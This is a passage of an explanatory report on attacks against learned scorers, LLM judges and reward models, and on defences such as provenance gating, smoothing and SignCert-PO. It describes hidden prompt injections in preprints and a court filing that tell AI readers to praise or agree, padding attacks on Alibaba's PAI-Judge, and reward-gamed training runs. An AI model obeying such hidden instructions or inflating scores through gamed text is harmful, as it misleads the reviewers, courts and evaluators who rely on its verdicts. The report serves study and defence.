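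None of these attacks was designed with the defence in mind, so an attacker who knew about it might succeed more often. In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) measured that difference for Jev, a commercial model that returns only a probability, an option or a score. Their attacker can attach up to ten short comments to a case, each labelled as coming from outside. One language model writes comments that reinterpret the existing facts, for example by arguing that a sarcastic remark in a film review was praise. A second model discards any comment that adds a fact. The comments therefore don't change which decision is correct, but they reversed 75 of the 216 decisions Jev had got right.

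Wang and colleagues then tested several defences in two ways. First, they resubmitted the 75 successful sets of comments with the defence in place. Second, they reran the whole search against the defended model on a smaller set of about 60 cases.

| Defence | Old attacks blocked | Fall in successes when the attack adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to disregard the comments | 55% | 30% |
| Markers around the comments | 57% | 30% |
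| A marker in place of every space | 49% | 24% |
| Task repeated after the comments | 41% | 38% |
| Human review of low-confidence decisions | 64% | 38% |
| Filter for comments that reinterpret the question | 65% | 62% |

The first three defences in the table lost about half of their apparent protection once the attack could adapt. The human-review rule lost about two-fifths, and it also sent 26% of the correct, unattacked decisions to a reviewer. Repeating the task lost very little protection, but it had blocked the fewest old attacks. The filter held up best. It caught 46 of 51 comments that reinterpreted the question, but most of the attacks that still succeeded used a different kind of argument. The samples are small, with only 8 to 16 attacks still succeeding against each defence.

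### Changing the evaluation

A developer can also have the scorer compare two texts instead of scoring one. This gave good protection against universal phrases, but Zheng and colleagues designed their constant reply for comparisons, and it won most of them. Comparison also takes more calls to the scorer, because ranking 16 summaries takes 16 calls if it scores each one but 240 if it compares every pair in both orders.

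Removing the question from the judge's prompt stopped Qwen2.5-72B from accepting trivial replies to arithmetic questions. Zhao and colleagues recommend this for mathematics but warn that judges often need the question in other subjects. For instance, if the reference answer lists four causes of a war, a judge cannot tell whether an answer with two is complete without seeing how many the question asked for. Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts was unreliable. It lowered the average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

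*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* also searched for a safer prompt, replacing one component of the Arena-Hard template at a time and keeping the changes that made an attack fail more often. The search used one judge, OpenChat-3.5, one attack and one pair of languages. On Mistral-7B, the new prompt cut that attack's success from 96.3% to 14.2%. The paper concludes that the new prompt is consistently better than existing ones, but in its own results for OpenChat-3.5, the average success of three attacks rose from 2.1% with the Arena-Hard template to 6.1% with the new prompt. The attacks were also handwritten and were not adapted to the new prompt.

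Panels of scorers should help when their members make different mistakes. One way to combine reward models, called uncertainty-weighted optimisation, uses

average score − λ · variance of the scores,

where λ sets the penalty for disagreement. Suppose λ is 0.5. Scores of 9, 9 and 3 have an average of 7 and a variance of 8, so the combined score is 3. But if all three models wrongly give a bad answer a 9, the variance is zero and the answer keeps its 9.

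Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks transfer weakly between reward models, which favours using panels. However, the nine judges mentioned earlier made overlapping errors, which weakens the case for panels, and an adaptive attacker can search for text that misleads every member at once.

Ono and colleagues tested a panel of three reward models in ordinary training, without an attacker, and got mixed results. They used smaller models so that the panel's total size matched that of a single reward model. For one policy trained to write summaries, the panel reduced the share of answers preferred to a human-written reference from 21.0% to 6.1%. On general instructions, it raised another policy's share from 26.9% to 38.3%.

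### Keeping outsiders' text away from the decision

The defence that did best in the study by Wang and colleagues, Provenance Gate, relies on information about who supplied each piece of text rather than on examining the comments. It runs the model on only the original record and any additions from authorised sources, and uses that decision. If comments from outsiders would have changed the decision, the gate reports an attempted attack.

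The gate blocked all 300 successful attacks that Wang and colleagues replayed, across six models. An adaptive attack cannot do better, because text the attacker controls never affects the output. The proof of this assumes that the application labels every source correctly and that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. An attacker who can slip text into the trusted record defeats the gate. The gate also doesn't correct the model's own errors in judging that record.

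The gate needs at most one extra query. Its greater drawback is that an outsider who points out a real mistake cannot correct it without going through an authorised reviewer. The gate can also delay changes from authorised sources, because it uses the model to check whether they alter the facts or the decision rule, and sends apparent rule changes to a person. Jev passed every legitimate change in one test, but the smallest model wrongly held back 45.5% of them.

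Wang and colleagues suggest that the same approach would work for language-model judges, and it would in some cases, such as a judge that reads customers' comments about a complaint along with the company's own records. But most of the scorers in this report evaluate text that the attacker wrote. A school that removed everything the student supplied would have no essay to grade. Provenance checks can still protect the reference answer, the marking scheme and any outside evidence the grader uses.

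### Guarantees

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee without removing the attacker's input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed it in its best-known form in 2019. To classify x, the system makes many copies of it, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. If that label has probability p, and p is above one half, then no change to x smaller than

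R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in x, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case. Changing x by R shifts the cloud of noisy copies by R/σ standard deviations. The worst boundary between labels is a flat one perpendicular to the shift, in which case the top label's share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ). With p = 0.9, the share stays above one half until the cloud has moved by 1.28 standard deviations, a distance of 0.64 when σ is 0.5.

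The colour images described earlier each consist of 268,203 numbers, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of up to 0.64 to a single number if the others stay the same. If the change is spread evenly across all the numbers, the radius covers a change of only about 0.0012 to each, less than a third of the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

The system also has to estimate p by running the classifier many times. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23. More noise can give a larger radius, but it also hides detail in the image and makes the classifier less accurate. Apart from the small chance of a sampling error, no adaptive attack can succeed within the radius, but the guarantee doesn't cover attacks beyond it.

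Smoothing suits text poorly because numerical noise can't be added directly to words. A system can instead delete or replace words at random, but the guarantee then covers only a limited number of changed words, and an attacker who pads an essay with three paragraphs would exceed that limit. The noise also affects what many text scorers measure. Raina and colleagues make this objection to smoothing and to defences that paraphrase the input, since both can change a text's fluency and style. For example, a grader that replaced random words in an essay before marking its grammar would be marking errors it had introduced.

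Ono and colleagues adapted the guaranteed radius to the training of language models. An error in the reward does the most harm when it puts an answer on the wrong side of its group's average, as in the earlier example of the padded answer, so they calculated how much the reward model would have to change before the answer switched sides.

The reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers h and multiplies these by a list of weights w to get the score. If answer j scores Aⱼ above or below the group's average, the smallest change to w that could reverse the sign of Aⱼ is

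Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖,

where h̄ is the group's average h. Their training method, SignCert-PO, then multiplies Aⱼ by 1 − ε/Δⱼ, where ε is the size of error in w that the developer wants to allow for. Suppose two answers are both at a distance of 4 from h̄, one leads the average by 1 point and the other by 0.2, and ε is 0.1. Their radii are 0.25 and 0.05. The first answer's effect on training shrinks to 60% of its original size, while the second's is reversed, because an error of 0.1 could have put that answer on the other side of the average.

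In the smallest summarisation experiment, SignCert-PO raised the share of answers preferred to a human-written reference from 21.0% to 60.0% without lengthening training. In five of six settings, it scored highest of the methods compared. In the sixth it reached 66.0%, slightly below training without it (66.9%) and well below a rival method (78.3%). It also did not replace the KL penalty, since true quality collapsed even with SignCert-PO when the penalty was very small.

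This guarantee is much narrower than the one from smoothing. It covers changes to the reward model's final weights, not changes to the text, so it gives no protection against someone who submits a misleading answer. It also doesn't show that the sign is right, only that a small change to those weights would not reverse it, so a worthless answer with a large enough lead can have a large radius. The evidence that answers improve also depends on learned scorers. The researchers used another reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano in place of human judgement, both to choose each method's settings and to make the final comparison.

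## Do such attacks happen outside the laboratory?

Spammers have been getting past learned filters since at least 2003. But researchers carried out most of the other attacks described so far, often with far more access than an outsider would have. Some specialists doubt that real attackers do anything similar.

### The sceptical case

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues criticised the large literature on protecting image classifiers from tiny changes. They looked for a real product where an attacker would need a change that no human could notice, and found no compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the video obviously to get it past a copyright detector, because viewers will put up with it. Knocking over a stop sign is an easier and more reliable way to make a self-driving car miss it than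 designing a subtle pattern of stickers.

Robustness to tiny changes may also not carry over to cruder ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack. It held up well against small changes to every pixel, but a line drawn across the image at a random angle fooled it after a median of six tries.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his co-authors' claim that a defence which causes more errors on ordinary inputs should be assumed to make a system less secure. He argued that it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, and that developers should weigh accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy under attack by how often they expect attackers. In one example, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.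 Developers need to know how common attacks are to use this calculation.

The objection to tiny changes is weaker against experiments on text. Perelman's nonsense essays and the fixed replies that won chatbot benchmarks did not depend on hiding anything from a human reader. Gilmer and colleagues also exempted earlier research on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) raise a broader objection in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They argue that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples.

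Apruzzese and colleagues also got data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to check them. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked more closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

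Their third piece of evidence is a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last, so the attack with the fewest queries may not have taken the least work.

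*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the argument for systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients, and its owner does not let them query it. According to the paper, the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model.

This evidence could easily miss a skilled attacker. The experts saw the phishing pages because the detector was uncertain about them, so a page that it confidently classified as harmless would not have been in the sample. An attacker who follows Biggio and colleagues' advice to aim for misclassification by a wide margin would produce such a page. The incident database has a similar gap, because the victim of a successful evasion often has nothing to report. Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients,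 and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Attackers can also automate a search without computing gradients, as the Boundary Attack does. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes this reply directly. An attacker could follow much the same steps as a gradient-based method but choose candidate changes at random and keep the best. The 2022 paper's title may therefore be true even if automated attacks are common.

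### Spam, malware, fraud and hiring

Evasion is well documented where attackers gain from it. Gilmer and colleagues describe spammers who misspell telltale words or put the advertisement in an image designed to avoid detection. Malware authors encrypt their programs and vary the part that decrypts them, so that copies of the same program look different. People who stream pirated video crop the picture or film a television screen. These tricks change the systems' decisions, although some target checks that involve no machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues add that companies often assume a determined attacker can fool the learned malware detectors they use.

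The design of a large system can discourage attackers from searching for inputs that evade it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries, and a spammer has to get past every layer. The system also delays its verdict, which makes it harder for the spammer to tell which change worked.

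There is much less evidence about hiring. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, mentions that job applicants have hidden white text in their résumés to deceive automated screeners, but doesn't say how many did so or whether it got anyone an interview.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported that 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) contained hidden instructions, in white or tiny type, for AI systems to review them favourably. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. These instructions were prompt injections, and would also be evasion attacks if they caused a wrong verdict.

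Lin searched for typical phrases and found 18 preprints with instructions to AI reviewers, all on arXiv and none on four other preprint sites. Ten contained only a demand for a positive review, three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained instructions on which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. Much of the wording was nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied it from one another.

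Lin calls the count a lower bound. A keyword search finds only the wording that the searcher thinks of, and authors could include the text in the version they send to reviewers but remove it from the public one.

The most common commands may not have worked very well. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) took one found in real preprints and added it to two papers that a conference had rejected. They asked GPT-4o to review each version five times. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and the reviews still listed weaknesses. But the ratings were already so high without the command that they had little room to rise.

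Other commands do work in experiments. Collu and colleagues wrote stronger commands, which generally worked when tested on 26 rejected papers. Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss hid instructions in about 500 accepted papers and had a language model review them. Instructions in English, Japanese and Chinese substantially changed the scores and the accept-or-reject decisions, while instructions in Arabic had little or no effect.

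No conference decision is known to have changed because of a hidden prompt. *Publication Ethics*, from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports a handful of hidden prompts among the papers accepted in 2025. Their acceptance doesn't show that the prompts helped, since the conference had forbidden reviewers to use language models and the papers might have been accepted anyway. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 sources, warns that a changed score in an experiment does not by itself show an effect on a conference's decisions.

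Some of the commands probably did reach an AI reader, though. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that 21% of the reviews at one 2025 AI conference were likely AI-generated. If each review independently had a 21% chance of being AI-generated, a paper with four reviews would have a 61% chance (1 − 0.79⁴) of getting at least one from an AI.

The best evidence that hidden text can affect real reviews comes from a trap set by the organisers of ICML 2026. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) explains that they hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers, so that any review a language model helped to write would include telltale phrases. According to Semafor, the trap caught about 2% of authors, who also have to review other people's papers, and the organisers rejected their submissions because they had used AI to review. The hidden text therefore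 changed reviews by people who had not volunteered for an experiment. But getting a model to include a phrase is probably easier than getting it to recommend a bad paper.

Conferences have responded mainly with rules and screening. ICML called authors' hidden prompts scientific misconduct and compared them to offering a reviewer a bribe. It did not reject the papers it identified in 2025, because the conference was about a week away, but it reported their authors to its board. For 2026, ICML banned prompt injection by authors and used detectors to look for it. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, treats an author's hidden prompt as attempted collusion and also holds the reviewer responsible for whatever the AI writes. Hidden prompts that conferences use to catch AI-written reviews have been more controversial. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts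 to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes a computer scientist who thinks they damage trust by presuming bad faith.

After being found out, one author told Nikkei Asia that the prompt had been inappropriate and that the paper would be withdrawn. Another defended the practice as a check on "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Lin finds this hard to believe because the prompts asked for praise, whereas a prompt meant to catch such reviewers would ask for something neutral or absurd, such as a review of a different paper.

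### A court filing

In August 2026, a court in Connecticut revealed that a man representing himself in a lawsuit had hidden instructions in his filings. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that he used white three-point type to instruct any AI model reading the document to agree with it. Someone at the court noticed that two of the filings had more white space than his others. The court doesn't use AI to process documents, so the hidden text could not have changed its decision.

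The judge issued a 14-page sanctions decision. He objected that the message was secret, so the other side could not see or answer it, and he said that honest use of AI could help people who can't afford a lawyer.

The man told Koebler that the text was an "audit". He argued that if the court used no AI, nobody would ever find the instruction, and if it did use one, the AI would respond and reveal its use. He was wrong about the first part, because a person found the text. Lin's objection to the authors' excuse also applies here, because an auditor could have asked for a harmless code word instead of agreement.

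### A test of Alibaba's judge

PAI-Judge is a commercial evaluation service from the Chinese company Alibaba. It scores a text from 0 to 10 on accuracy, fluency, consistency, relevance and helpfulness, and gives an overall score. Customers can't see its underlying model, its prompt or any defences it has. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* describes an attack on the service through its public interface. The attack was a researchers' test on a working product, not a real incident.

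The researchers started with a flawed answer and tried five handwritten attacks and one that an automated search had produced elsewhere, but these hardly changed the scores. They then had Qwen2.5-7B rewrite the answer repeatedly, keeping its errors and guided only by PAI-Judge's scores. This did not reliably raise the scores either. Finally, they added long, repetitive and irrelevant text to the end of the rewritten answer.

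As the length of the added text varied, the average of the five sub-scores ranged from about 3 to 8, and the overall score from about 4 to 8. Both were about 8 at the greatest length reported. Scores from a second version of the service, PAI-Judge Plus, were more erratic. At one length its average sub-score was nearly 9, but at two others its overall score was about 1.

The results come from a single answer, so they don't show how often the attack would work. It's also unclear how much the rewriting contributed, since changing only the length of the added text moved the scores so much. An attacker who can submit many versions could keep the one with the highest score, but an attacker with a single attempt might get a score of 1. The researchers shared their findings with the PAI team.

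### Who searches, and how often?

The documented attackers mostly use simple tricks that they work out by hand or copy from someone else, which fits the account of Apruzzese and colleagues. But the attackers who used preprints and court filings may also be the easiest to catch, because they left a plain command in a public document. A keyword search would not find a fluent false claim or a few well-chosen words of praise, and neither would leave a strange gap on the page.

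Automated search is most plausible where queries are cheap and the scorer returns a number, as with public translation metrics and open reward models. Attackers can run these on their own computers, so the owner won't notice the search. A paid service such as PAI-Judge costs more to query, but it returns six scores each time. Ordinary training can accidentally perform the same kind of search, as in the run that collapsed into empty openers. Language models have also reduced the expertise an attacker needs, since they can write and revise the candidates.

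An exam candidate or a litigant usually gets only one attempt, so they would have to rely on a phrase that someone else had found. The near-identical prompts in the preprints show that such text can spread easily.

Nobody can estimate how common attacks are from the cases above, because these include only attacks that somebody happened to notice. The owner of a scorer would need to check a random sample of all submissions in their original form. Suppose reviewers check 2,000 submissions and find six attacks. The estimated rate is 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 0.7%. To find out how many attacks the reviewers miss, the owner could secretly add 40 known attacks to the sample. If the reviewers find 30 of these, they probably also miss about a quarter of the real attacks, and the estimate rises to 0.4%.

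To learn whether the attacks worked, the owner would have to remove the suspicious text from each item, rerun the same version of the scorer, and have people grade the item without seeing either score. Records of the final decision would show whether a changed score affected it. Logs of how many similar versions each person submitted would help distinguish an automated search from a single guess. Conferences have an extra difficulty, because when a reviewer secretly uses a chatbot, the organisers have no record of the model or the prompt.
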